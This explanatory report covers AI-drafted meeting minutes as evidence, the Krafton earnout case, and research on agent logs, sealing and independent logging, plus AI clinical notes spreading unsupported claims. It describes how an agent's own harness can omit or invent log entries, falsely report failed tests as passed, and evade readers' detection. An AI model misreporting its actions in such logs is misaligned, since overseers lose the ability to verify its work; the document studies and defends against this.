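Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, every company must record minutes of its directors' meetings and keep them for at least ten years (section 248). The directors usually correct a draft and approve it at their next meeting, and the chair signs it. Under section 249, minutes are evidence of the proceedings if they appear to be authenticated by the chairman of that meeting or the next one. If the minutes were made as section 248 requires, the law also treats the meeting as duly held, its proceedings as having duly taken place and its appointments as valid "until the contrary is proved".

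The word "duly" suggests that this last rule is mainly about procedure, such as whether the directors had proper notice. The *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845*, in the Irish Statute Book, also dealt with procedure. It let courts receive entries signed by the chairman without proof that the meeting was properly convened. On that reading, a signed line about the night shift is evidence that the board agreed to close it, and a judge can still weigh it against other evidence. If nobody offers any, the judge will probably accept that the board agreed.

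Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* requires companies to record a meeting's proceedings in a minute book within one month and to have the chair sign the minutes within a "reasonable time" (section 251A, AustLII). A minute recorded and signed in this way is evidence of what it records "unless the contrary is proved". Hogan-Doran and Gration interpret this as shifting the burden to the company and its directors to prove the minute wrong.

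The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Weeden v Rambaldi* (2013) suggests that section 251A(6) has a weaker effect. Creditors had met to replace a bankrupt man's trustee, and the parties disagreed about whether the meeting had appointed one trustee or two. According to a guide on Mondaq, the court held that the section creates no presumption and requires a judge to weigh the evidence for and against the recorded event. If that evidence is evenly balanced, the judge would accept the minute on the barristers' reading, but on the court's reading the party with the ordinary burden of proof would lose.

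The James Hardie case shows how hard it is to contradict minutes from memory. Australia's companies regulator accused directors of approving a misleading stock exchange announcement at a meeting in February 2001. The minutes recorded the approval, and the board adopted them in April. At the trial, witnesses described conversations from many years earlier. The High Court called the minutes a "formal and near contemporaneous record" and held that, without evidence to the contrary, they were enough to prove the regulator's case.

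According to Mondaq's *James Hardie High Court decision evidentiary importance of board meeting minutes*, the directors cited contrary evidence that the company had altered the draft announcement after the meeting and that nobody had formally tabled it. The company had also missed the deadlines for signing and entering the minutes, so the regulator could not rely on section 251A. The court still gave the minutes great weight because the board had adopted them as accurate soon after the event.

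None of these rules depends on who or what drafted the minutes. While the sentence "The board agreed to close the night shift" appears only in an AI summary, anyone who relies on it has to explain where it came from. Once the directors approve it and the chair signs the minutes, it becomes the directors' own account, and a director who later denies that a vote took place has to contradict a document they approved. Australian law makes it an offence to put a statement in such a record knowing that it is false, but a chair who signs an AI draft without reading it doesn't know about any false statements it contains.

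Omissions can hurt directors too. In one Australian case, directors said they had discussed matters that the minutes did not mention, and the judge took the omission as a sign that they had discussed them barely or not at all. Another judge refused to draw that conclusion merely because minutes lacked detail, since nobody expects them to be a transcript. If software left a director's objection out of the minutes, a court following the first judge's approach could doubt that the director had raised it.

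The board can correct a draft before approving it, and should record what it changed. But Australia's one-month deadline for entering minutes in the minute book often falls before the next meeting, so a company may enter a draft before the directors have considered it. Hogan-Doran and Gration advise keeping the earlier version in some form after the board amends it, to prove that the company met the deadline. If the company entered an unchecked AI draft, keeping that version will leave any mistakes in the minute book alongside the corrections.

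### Minutes in American courts

The United States has no general federal counterpart to section 249, because most company law is state law. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, requires an officer to record the proceedings of directors' meetings in a book. In federal courts, the effect of minutes depends largely on the rules of evidence and on which side wants to use them.

Once a board approves its minutes, an opponent can use them against the company more easily than the company can use them in its own favor. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a statement that a party has adopted is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party, and a board clearly adopts its minutes by approving them. A company that wants to use its own minutes usually needs the business records exception. It will also need a good explanation if it disowns a line its board approved.

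### The night-shift summary as a business record

On 3 February, a worker on the night shift at the packaging company reports a faulty safety guard. On 20 February the company closes the shift, and the worker sues, alleging retaliation. The company answers that its board had already approved the closure on 12 January, and offers the AI summary of that meeting as proof. Nobody reviewed the summary. The approved minutes say only that the board "discussed staffing", and the meeting platform has deleted the recording and transcript.

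The company's lawyers could first argue that the summary isn't hearsay, because software is not a declarant. If the judge applies the business records rule anyway, several of its conditions look easy to meet. The software produced the summary within minutes of the meeting. The information came from directors who knew what they had decided and had a duty to the company, unlike the bystanders in *Johnson v. Lutz*. The company holds board meetings regularly and summarises all of them this way. An IT manager can explain how the platform stores the files. The summary also predates the complaint, so nobody could have slanted it to defeat the claim.

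The worker's lawyers can answer that the directors supplied only a conversation, in which nobody said "agreed". No person with knowledge wrote or checked the sentence. Running the same software at every meeting is a regular practice, but courts trust regular records because people check and use them, and nobody at this company did either. If the company also has a policy, as governance advisers recommend, that AI summaries are temporary aids and only the minutes are official, it would be asking the court to rely on a document that it had told its own staff not to rely on.

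The minutes also weaken the company's position. A board that had decided to close a shift would normally have recorded the decision, so the phrase "discussed staffing" is some evidence that the board made no such decision. The judge could still admit the summary and let the jury weigh it against the minutes, because the worker has to show that the summary is untrustworthy. Excluding the summary seems better, at least if no director will testify that the board agreed to the closure. If a director will, the jury can hear that testimony tested in cross-examination, and the summary adds little.

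The company would be in a weaker position if it had made the summary later. Software can summarize a stored transcript at any time, in answer to any question. Suppose the company's lawyer had received the worker's complaint and then asked for "a summary of the board's decision to close the night shift". That wording presupposes that there was a decision. The lawyer also wants the document for a lawsuit, which was the objection to the railroad's statement in *Palmer v. Hoffman*. Software has no motive, but the person who writes the prompt may have one, so a court should know when someone generated a summary and what they asked for.

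If the summary had hurt the company's case, the worker could have offered it as evidence, and each side would have made the other's argument. The company would have pointed out that it never adopted the text. The worker would have replied that managers received the summary, acted on its list of tasks and corrected nothing.

### *Fortis v. Krafton*

*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, a March 2026 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, shows what courts do with informal records, although it concerns chatbot conversations and ordinary notes, not AI meeting summaries. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million in 2021. It also promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough (an earnout), and agreed that three executives would keep operational control and that it could dismiss them only for cause.

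In May 2025, Krafton forecast that the studio's next game would probably trigger an earnout payment of about $192 million. The chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying it. Its response was that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, and it later generated a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". Krafton followed most of this plan over the next month. It locked the studio out of Steam, the platform where the studio would have released the game, and on 1 July it dismissed the three executives for allegedly planning to release the game too early.

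PYMNTS reports that Kim deleted the conversations, but that they surfaced anyway and the court quoted them. According to the opinion, Kim admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. The court still knew of ChatGPT's answer in that conversation because Kim had complained about it in a Slack message to a colleague. The plan that the court quoted at length came from a copy Kim had shared with another colleague.

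The court also relied on a Krafton employee's notes on a 20 May meeting. According to the notes, Kim said that paying the earnout could significantly reduce the studio's book value. Kim confirmed this in testimony, so the court did not have to decide whether the notes alone could prove it. An AI summary could likewise become reliable evidence if the person it describes confirms it under oath.

ChatGPT's plan included "systematic materials for legal defense", such as contract memoranda and a log of all communications. If Krafton had offered such a log as evidence in its own favour, the studio's side could have objected under *Palmer* that Krafton made it for the dispute.

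The law firm memorandum *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) emphasizes Krafton's AI chats. They were vivid evidence of motive, but Krafton lost because it could not prove that it had cause, as the contract defined it, to dismiss the executives. The court reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the earnout period and left any damages for a later phase.

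Other recent cases over AI records concern secrecy and consent. PYMNTS describes a split over whether lawyer-client privilege protects conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that it did not cover a defendant's exchanges with a consumer AI service, a week after a court in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Plaintiffs have sued the notetaker company Otter for allegedly recording people without permission, and Fireflies for allegedly making a voiceprint of a woman who had never opened an account. None of these disputes were about whether an AI summary reported a meeting accurately, so they do not yet show how courts would treat the night-shift line.

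### Deleting the recording once the minutes are approved

Governance institutes mostly want companies to keep the minutes and discard everything else. The Australian joint statement says signed minutes should be the "sole, permanent record" of a meeting, since leftover notes and transcripts may contradict them. In November 2026 the UK's Chartered Governance Institute published *Digital Boardroom Governance*, its guidance on managing meeting information. *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance that draws on this guidance, recommends deleting AI material once the board has approved the minutes, unless the company has a legal reason to preserve it. Deletion should cover chat histories and action lists as well as recordings.

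One good reason for this advice is that a recording preserves jokes, half-formed ideas and legal advice, and an opponent can quote any of them out of context. Clifford Chance also warns of summaries that report a decision about the workforce while the board is still considering options. In many countries a company must consult employee representatives before making large changes, so a false "agreed" could make it look as if the board had decided before consulting them.

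Yet the recording could also be used to correct the false "agreed". A company that deletes it relies on the directors to have found every mistake before they approved the minutes. The joint statement tells them to check an AI draft against their own recollection of the meeting, but the experiment on AI-written police reports found that false details in a report can distort what its readers remember. The statement's advice that the company secretary should still take notes during the meeting is a better safeguard, because those notes are written before any draft exists.

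Australian courts have accepted both destroying and keeping meeting notes. In one case, a judge drew no adverse conclusion from a policy of destroying directors' own notes. In another, a judge reconstructed a meeting from a company secretary's detailed handwritten notes. Hogan-Doran and Gration conclude that a company may destroy drafts and notes under its usual policy, unless someone will probably need them in a lawsuit that has begun or is likely.

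American companies have a similar duty to preserve evidence once they reasonably expect litigation. Koestel (2026) reports in *AI meeting transcripts pose new litigation discovery risks* that many meeting platforms automatically delete recordings and transcripts after 30 to 90 days. The company therefore has to switch off deletion in time. Koestel adds that it must preserve the meeting's chat messages separately, including those that participants thought were private.

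The packaging company's platform deletes files after 60 days, so the recording of the January meeting was due to be deleted on 13 March. If the worker's lawyer wrote on 2 March threatening to sue, the company had eleven days to stop the deletion. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to cure the harm if a party lost electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps and nothing can replace that evidence. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the recording was unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the worker of it. Forgetting to change the deletion setting would not normally meet that test, even though the worker would have lost the best proof that nobody voted.

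Some firms may not be free to delete AI meeting notes. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires American broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities, to keep business communications, including internal ones, for at least three years, and to keep minute books for as long as the firm exists. Rule 4511 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires firms to keep records required by FINRA's own rules for six years if no other retention period applies. A summary that the software emails to everyone at the meeting looks like an internal communication, so deleting it after the board approves the minutes could break the SEC's rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a transcript that nobody sends. Broker-dealers must also store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite them, or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original. If someone corrects "agreed" to "discussed" in one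 of these records, the firm must still be able to produce the first version.

Other companies could reduce the conflict by checking the few most important lines of the minutes while the recording still exists. Before the chair signs, the company secretary would compare every decision, vote and objection in the minutes with the recording and note when each occurs. This would take only a few minutes for most meetings, because boards make few decisions. For the 12 January meeting, the secretary would have found no vote on the night shift in the recording. Like a clinic with its audio, the company could then keep the recording for a short, fixed period after approval in case a director objects. Chairs can make the check easier by reading each resolution aloud and calling for a vote.

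## What lets an outsider check a record: agent logs and decision records

A company secretary can check minutes against a recording, which does not depend on who drafted the minutes. There is usually no such independent record to check an AI agent's log against. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending emails. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called a harness, passes it information, carries out the actions it requests (tool calls) and writes the log. The log therefore comes from the same system whose work it records.

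Suppose a boiler manufacturer uses an agent for warranty claims, and a customer complains that the agent ignored one of her service invoices. The manufacturer can show her a log entry for every invoice the agent opened, but that log comes from the software she is complaining about. California's audit trails for police reports at least point to a recording to check the report against.

### Gaps in ordinary logs

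*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, leaves some of the model's tool calls out of its logs. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, affecting 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies rejected for containing several calls, 14 were missing because SWE-agent did not accept one of the call's settings, and the researchers could not explain the other two.

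SWE-agent's logs leave out the calls it rejected. Those calls never ran, so they changed nothing on the computer, but an investigator may need to know what the model tried to do, such as delete a folder. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from a log alone whether it is one of the misleading ones.

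The researchers also had an AI model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model found no such record in any of them. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only a log that the software itself wrote and could add to but not change. The model had to cite a file and line for each verdict, and a model from another company also found no such record. People checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

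### What a digital seal proves

The simplest protection for a log is a digital seal. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry, and any change to the entry changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry also includes the hash of the one before, so after a later edit the hashes no longer match. A digital signature adds evidence of who sealed the log.

A seal such as a hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made the harness write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a statement the model never made. All 28 logs passed the chain's verification, because the chain protects whatever the harness writes, accurate or not.

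European law makes the same distinction. Under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), courts presume that data under a "qualified" electronic seal, the most strictly regulated kind, are intact and come from the stated source. They do not presume that the data are accurate. If the boiler manufacturer sealed its log this way, courts would presume that nobody had edited it, but the manufacturer would still have to prove that the agent had read the invoice.

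*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) and reports that only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Stronger protection makes later edits harder to hide, which matters if a company might alter its log after a complaint, but it does not make the log complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that seals agents' logs and anchors them on a blockchain. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals because the system can protect only the events that reach it.

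*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls and reasoning, and asks the organisations that deploy agents to make the logs tamper-evident. Both steps would help investigators, but neither would give them a second record to compare with the one produced by the harness, the software that runs the agent.

### What readers notice

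Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could make up for the missing check by having three AI models read the logs of 140 runs, in which agents had worked on 14 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault the agent had been dealing with in 91 per cent of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 per cent. None of them did so in more than 17 per cent of runs when given only the final code.

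The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to quote the passages they relied on and mark as corroborated those that rested on more than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then classified the same passages by who had written them. Gemini marked about 96 per cent of its citations as corroborated, but the rule classified only 41 per cent that way, a gap of 55 points. The gap was 46 points for DeepSeek and 18 for Claude.

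The rule was lenient, because it counted a program's output as corroboration even when the harness itself had filed that output. Only 16 to 22 per cent of citations led to material from outside the harness. That material showed the failing test at the start and the code at the end, but nothing in between. A manager who asks a model to investigate an incident could therefore get the right diagnosis along with a false assurance that independent evidence supports it.

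The researchers then removed, changed or added one item in copies of 115 logs. They refined the changes until a strong model comparing each copy with its original side by side could not reliably pick the altered one, so the results apply only to careful alterations. Twenty people also read the altered copies.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
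| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85 per cent is less useful than it looks, because if one log in ten had been altered, fewer than a fifth of the logs it flagged would have been altered.

Omissions were especially hard to detect, as they were in AI scribes' notes. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 aider logs with a missing reply, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Invented statements were easier to detect. Claude flagged all 14 when asked the same question, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted every one as the agent's own report.

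### An independent log

Any harness has to exchange messages with the model and start programs on a computer. Dai and colleagues placed a separate logging process at both points, outside the harness's control. A short program compared this independent log with the harness's own. Items found only in the independent log were omissions by the harness, and items found only in the harness's log were invented or changed. Accountants do much the same when they compare a company's books with its bank statements.

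In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before any of the logs existed, then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It reported omissions in 15 of those 84, but these were real gaps that SWE-agent had left. Zero false alarms in 84 logs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. After the researchers added two more harnesses under the same rules, the totals were 116 of 122 alterations detected and no false alarms on 140 unaltered logs.

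Harnesses legitimately add some text, so the comparison needs a list of exceptions for each log format. In an earlier test, the program wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. After reading the logs, the researchers added more exceptions and reduced the false alarms to one. A company that installed an independent log without this work might get false alarms on about a third of its logs.

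The method also fails if the operator, who runs both the harness and the independent log, rewrites their records to match. A copy held by someone else can expose this. For the 84 runs, the model's provider had stored all 708 calls, and every copy matched the independent log exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73 per cent of the calls.

Logging the model's messages is not enough if the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in its own log. The researchers tested this with a harness that reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own log. The log of programs exposed the false reports in all 11 runs where they occurred, because a failed test returns a different exit code from a passed one. These results come from programming tasks limited to seven minutes, so they may not carry over to agents that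 work for days.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a different second writer, the service that receives the agent's request. The service would sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. In the warranty case, the invoice archive would sign a receipt each time the agent opened an invoice. The manufacturer would get receipts only from services that took part. Figuera analysed the protocol's security and measured the speed of its cryptography, but this work doesn't show how many services would agree to sign.

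An AI model brought in to audit another isn't necessarily independent of it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that when two agents built on the same underlying model agree, their agreement counts as one opinion, and it calls an audit based on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". It acknowledges that better evidence means keeping more records for longer, and recommends reserving the strongest protection for the records that matter most.

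### How far the courtroom comparison holds

Dai and colleagues use "hearsay" for a log that only its own writer supports. They say the courtroom rule means that a party's statement about its own conduct does not prove that conduct. The actual rule applies even to a letter from a stranger with nothing to gain, but it covers only people's statements, so a log that a harness writes automatically usually isn't hearsay.

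As with a board's minutes, it also matters which side offers the log. A guide from Indiana University explains that the rule letting an opponent use a party's statements against it does not let the party offer those statements itself. If the boiler manufacturer adopted its agent's log as its own account, the customer could rely on an entry showing that the agent had skipped her invoice. The manufacturer would need some other rule to rely on an entry showing that the agent had read it. The distinction makes sense because a company has little reason to invent entries that hurt it. A log can therefore be much stronger evidence against its operator than for it, which is easy to miss when the whole log is labeled "hearsay".

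The comparison better fits *Palmer v. Hoffman*, which concerned an engineer's statement after a railroad accident. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that if the statement were admissible, regularity "would become the test" instead of the signs that a record is reliable. The lower court's opinion, *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), quoted an earlier ruling about a streetcar conductor's accident report. The conductor had written it promptly and under company rules, but the judges still considered it self-serving wherever it favoured the company.

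A log that a company keeps mainly to satisfy auditors is open to the same objection. But companies also use agent logs to find faults and run the service, and the harness writes them before any dispute arises, so they are more like the payrolls and bills that the Court contrasted with accident reports.

No motive explains the gaps in SWE-agent's logs either, but they could still mislead a court. Rule 803(7), reproduced in *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, lets a party use the absence of an entry in regular business records to prove that something did not happen. A judge who applied that reasoning to a SWE-agent log might conclude that the model never attempted an action, when in fact the harness had not saved the attempt. The opposing party could object that the log is untrustworthy, but would probably need another record to discover the gap.

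### When a claim about an agent can be checked

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. They argue that anyone making a claim about an agent should first fix the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

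They illustrate this with an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The claim does not specify a period, a policy or a record. They rewrite it to cover every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each one was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a permission that named the recipient and the file. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that all external email passes through.

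For one email, all three logs match, so the email complied. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server's complete log records no permission. This email alone disproves the claim for the whole month. Whether a third email complied is unknown because the firm lost the server's log for that hour.

The gateway also shows four emails, but the agent's validly signed log shows only three. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth, so Zhao and colleagues leave the question undecided until another record shows who sent it.

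One violation contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no violation went unrecorded. Zhao and colleagues compare two possible histories to prove that the agent's own log can't provide this evidence. In one, the agent sends only approved emails. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email without logging it. The log and any seal on it are identical in both, so an auditor who sees only that log can't tell which history is real, and one who confirms the claim would be wrong in the second.

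The proof assumes that the independent logs are accurate and that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on real agents. A valid permission shows that someone approved the email, but not that they understood what they were approving.

An auditor can find a claim "undecidable", but a court would then rule against the side with the burden of proof. Putting that burden on the firm would give it a reason to keep better records.

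### What "accepted" leaves out

Even a complete and accurate log may not show what a decision meant. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep the evidence for a decision and its outcome, but often not the step between them. The paper is about unsettled claims, which nobody can decide just by inspecting the thing in question or mechanically applying an agreed rule. Once someone settles such a claim, the result often goes into a database as a single word, and later readers take it to mean more than it does.

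Suppose a customer asks the boiler manufacturer for a free pump in October 2026. She bought the boiler in March 2022 with a five-year warranty that requires yearly servicing, and one service was six weeks late. The agent recommends rejecting the claim, but a supervisor approves it, and the database entry changes to "accepted". The customer might take this as a promise to repair the whole boiler, while an accountant might take it as a finding that the pump was defective when new and bill the pump's supplier.

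Brandes wants a record that allows a reader to do four things with only the record and the items it cites: explain the status, see the limits on relying on it, work through the decision again, and challenge it. These uses lead to ten questions. Brandes argues for each question by removing it and showing that at least one of the uses then fails. A record of the warranty decision could answer them as follows:

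| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who was it? | The customer claimed a free replacement pump on 5 October 2026 |
| Why was the claim not already settled? | One service was six weeks late, and the policy excuses a delay only if it did not contribute to the fault |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Four service invoices, an engineer's report and the agent's recommendation to reject |
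| Who or what decided? | The warranty supervisor |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Warranty policy, version 3: the engineer found an electrical fault, which the supervisor judged unrelated to servicing |
| What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold? | Accepted for one pump and its fitting at the customer's address, until 31 January 2027 |
| What does the status not establish? | That the pump was defective when new, or that the warranty covers any other repair |
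| What must stay true for it to hold? | The invoices are genuine, and the engineer's finding stands |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Anyone can recheck the dates, but not recompute the supervisor's judgement about the cause |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | The customer can ask another supervisor to reconsider the scope; the supplier can ask to inspect the old pump |

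An accountant who read this record would know that "accepted" alone is not enough reason to bill the supplier. The record presents the agent's recommendation as evidence because Brandes's approach requires a separate statement of who adopted an AI's output and under which rule.

The supervisor should also make the record when deciding the claim. Brandes borrows this requirement from American administrative law, where courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it gives later.

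### A valid form with empty answers

Brandes separates four properties of a decision record that people easily confuse:

- **Form:** the record has the required parts, and they agree with one another. Software can check this.
- **Adequacy** means that the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge.
- **Truth** is whether the record describes the decision as it actually happened. Checking this requires evidence from outside the record.
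- **Correctness:** the decision itself was right.

A good record must be adequate and true, but the decision it describes can still be wrong.

Brandes tested how much a check of form can detect, using a schema (a machine-readable list of the parts a record must have) from an earlier project. A record passed even though all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were empty.

Brandes then made 164 copies of three invented records and put one defect in each copy. The schema rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required part but accepted the other 113, which had empty answers, missing details or contradictions. Three further checks caught all 113. Because Brandes designed the schema, the defects and the checks, we cannot predict from these results how many errors such checks would catch in real records.

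Even the full set of checks accepted stock answers. All five sample records supplied with the schema passed, although they gave the same vague way to challenge a decision, whether it was about a disputed label or about admitting a piece of software.

A false record also passed every check. Brandes took an invented decision on which reviewers had disagreed and rewrote the record to show unanimity, and nothing in it looked wrong. Similarly, the table above could look exactly the same if the warranty supervisor had approved the claim without opening the invoices. To find out whether the supervisor opened them, the manufacturer would need another record, such as an access log kept by the invoice archive.

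In another test, Brandes kept the record truthful but had the decider misapply the rule. The checks accepted this record too, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence. A truthful record therefore helps a person who wants to overturn a bad decision.

### Reasons from 25 platforms

Brandes also tried the ten questions on a format that other people designed. When online platforms restrict content or accounts, the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give users a statement of reasons. Platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026.

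The database has fields for full answers to four of the questions: what material the platform considered, who decided, under which rule, and what restriction resulted. It has room for only partial answers about what someone claimed and what the restriction does not establish. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The law does require the statement sent to the user to explain how to challenge the restriction, so the user may receive that information even though the public record lacks it.

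The platforms often did not use the fields they had. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb. A language model graded them under written rules, and Brandes checked the grades. Eighteen of the statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for this. Under a stricter reading, 24 lacked such an explanation. Only two statements addressed any of the four questions that the format has no field for.

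One platform filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another said it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement. Making a field compulsory doesn't ensure a useful answer, and in the second case it led the platform to enter a false date.

The sample is too small to support conclusions about the whole database, 23 of the statements came from a single day, and no independent person has repeated the grading. Brandes also did not test whether a fuller record helps readers understand or challenge decisions.

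Asking for more detail can encourage bad records. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who falsified records, and in one account staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Detailed records also take longer to write. Brandes would therefore require them only for unsettled claims whose outcome other people will rely on and could easily misread. An ordinary log entry would be enough if every service had been on time and the warranty plainly covered the pump.

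## AI-written notes read by later AI systems

Once a clinic files an AI-drafted note, another AI system may be the next to read it. Suppose the blood-thinner patient goes into hospital, and a model summarises her chart for the admitting doctor. It finds "patient stopped the blood thinner on 3 May" in the scribe's note and repeats it in the summary, which the hospital files. At discharge, another model reads the whole chart and finds the claim in both the note and the summary.

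The false line spread without anyone retraining the models, because each model wrote from a chart that already included what earlier models had written. This requires only software that reads and writes the same records, so it can happen within one hospital stay. Errors can also spread when new models are trained on AI-written text, but that takes longer.

### Adding AI summaries to old charts

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this on the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical-care patients. The notes predate language models, so the researchers could add AI text to charts that had none. They then had a "reader" model write the section of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay, and compared it with the clinician's own version.

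In the first experiment, the model Qwen3.8-27B summarised the earlier notes in each chart, and the researchers inserted its summaries between the existing notes. They tested seven amounts of inserted text, from 5 to 50 per cent of the final chart. Length alone might make a chart harder to summarise, so they also made versions with the same amount of other text in the same places. Some contained passages copied from the patient's earlier notes, and one contained boilerplate with no facts about the patient.

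The main reader model, Gemma-4-26B, did worse with the AI summaries than with the copied passages or the boilerplate. At the highest dose, an AI judge rated the accuracy of its text 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied passages. The effect was modest, about half the ordinary variation between runs, but it was consistent, since overlap with the wording of the clinician's text fell for all seven reader models.

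To test whether AI phrasing had caused the decline, the researchers had Qwen reword the copied passages while keeping their content. Rewording changed the overlap score by at most 0.07 percentage points. Compared with the reworded passages, the AI summaries lowered the score by 0.28, 0.59 and 0.92 points at doses of 10, 25 and 50 per cent. The decline therefore came from the summaries' content, not from AI having written them. When Qwen read its own summaries, it did about as badly as the main reader.

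The AI reader wrote longer discharge sections when the chart contained AI summaries, adding about five claims per section at the highest dose of summaries. Many of the extra claims were missing from the clinician's version, but few contradicted it, and a claim the clinician left out may still be true. Perhaps the summaries repeated minor details so often that the reader treated them as important, though the experiment did not test this.

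### Possible diagnoses that the chart did not support

The second experiment is closer to the blood-thinner case because it follows one unsupported statement. Clinicians often note conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms before confirming them or ruling them out. Liu and colleagues chose a condition that did not appear in the chart. They had Qwen reword one passage of an existing note, then make a second version of that passage that mentioned the condition as a possibility. The two charts differed only in that mention. Some of the chosen conditions often accompany the patient's main diagnosis ("related"), and others rarely do ("unrelated").

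A condition counted as propagated if it appeared in the summary of the altered chart but not in the summary of its twin. For the main reader, 24.6 per cent of related conditions and 16.1 per cent of unrelated ones did so, a difference that could be due to chance. The other readers varied widely:

| Reader model | Related | Unrelated | Accuracy rating on the original charts (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
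| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two reader models with the best accuracy ratings carried forward the most unsupported conditions, and the one with the worst carried forward the fewest. This may be because more accurate models pick up more of the chart, including its errors. Six models are too few to establish the pattern, and Llama-4-Scout does not fit it well. But a hospital should not assume that a more capable model will solve the problem.

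The AI readers almost never stated a possible condition as confirmed, doing so in their summaries for at most 0.6 per cent of the pairs. However, the prompt instructed them to hedge whatever the notes hedged, so a hospital with a less careful prompt might get a higher figure. A reader that repeated "possible" was also following its instructions, since nothing in the chart marked the mention as unsupported.

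Standard quality scores did not reveal the added conditions. The researchers compared the overall quality of summaries of the altered charts with that of summaries of the matching unaltered charts. Only two of the 70 comparisons showed a detectable difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. A hospital that monitors its software with average scores would therefore miss the problem.

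The rates also depend on how the false suggestion is worded. When a different model, Nemotron, wrote the insertions, only 10.2 per cent of related and 8.3 per cent of unrelated conditions reappeared. Nemotron typically added five or six words, while Qwen added 16. When the insertions were seven to twelve words long, conditions from both models reappeared at nearly the same rate, about 14 per cent. A passing mention may be easier for the next model to leave out.

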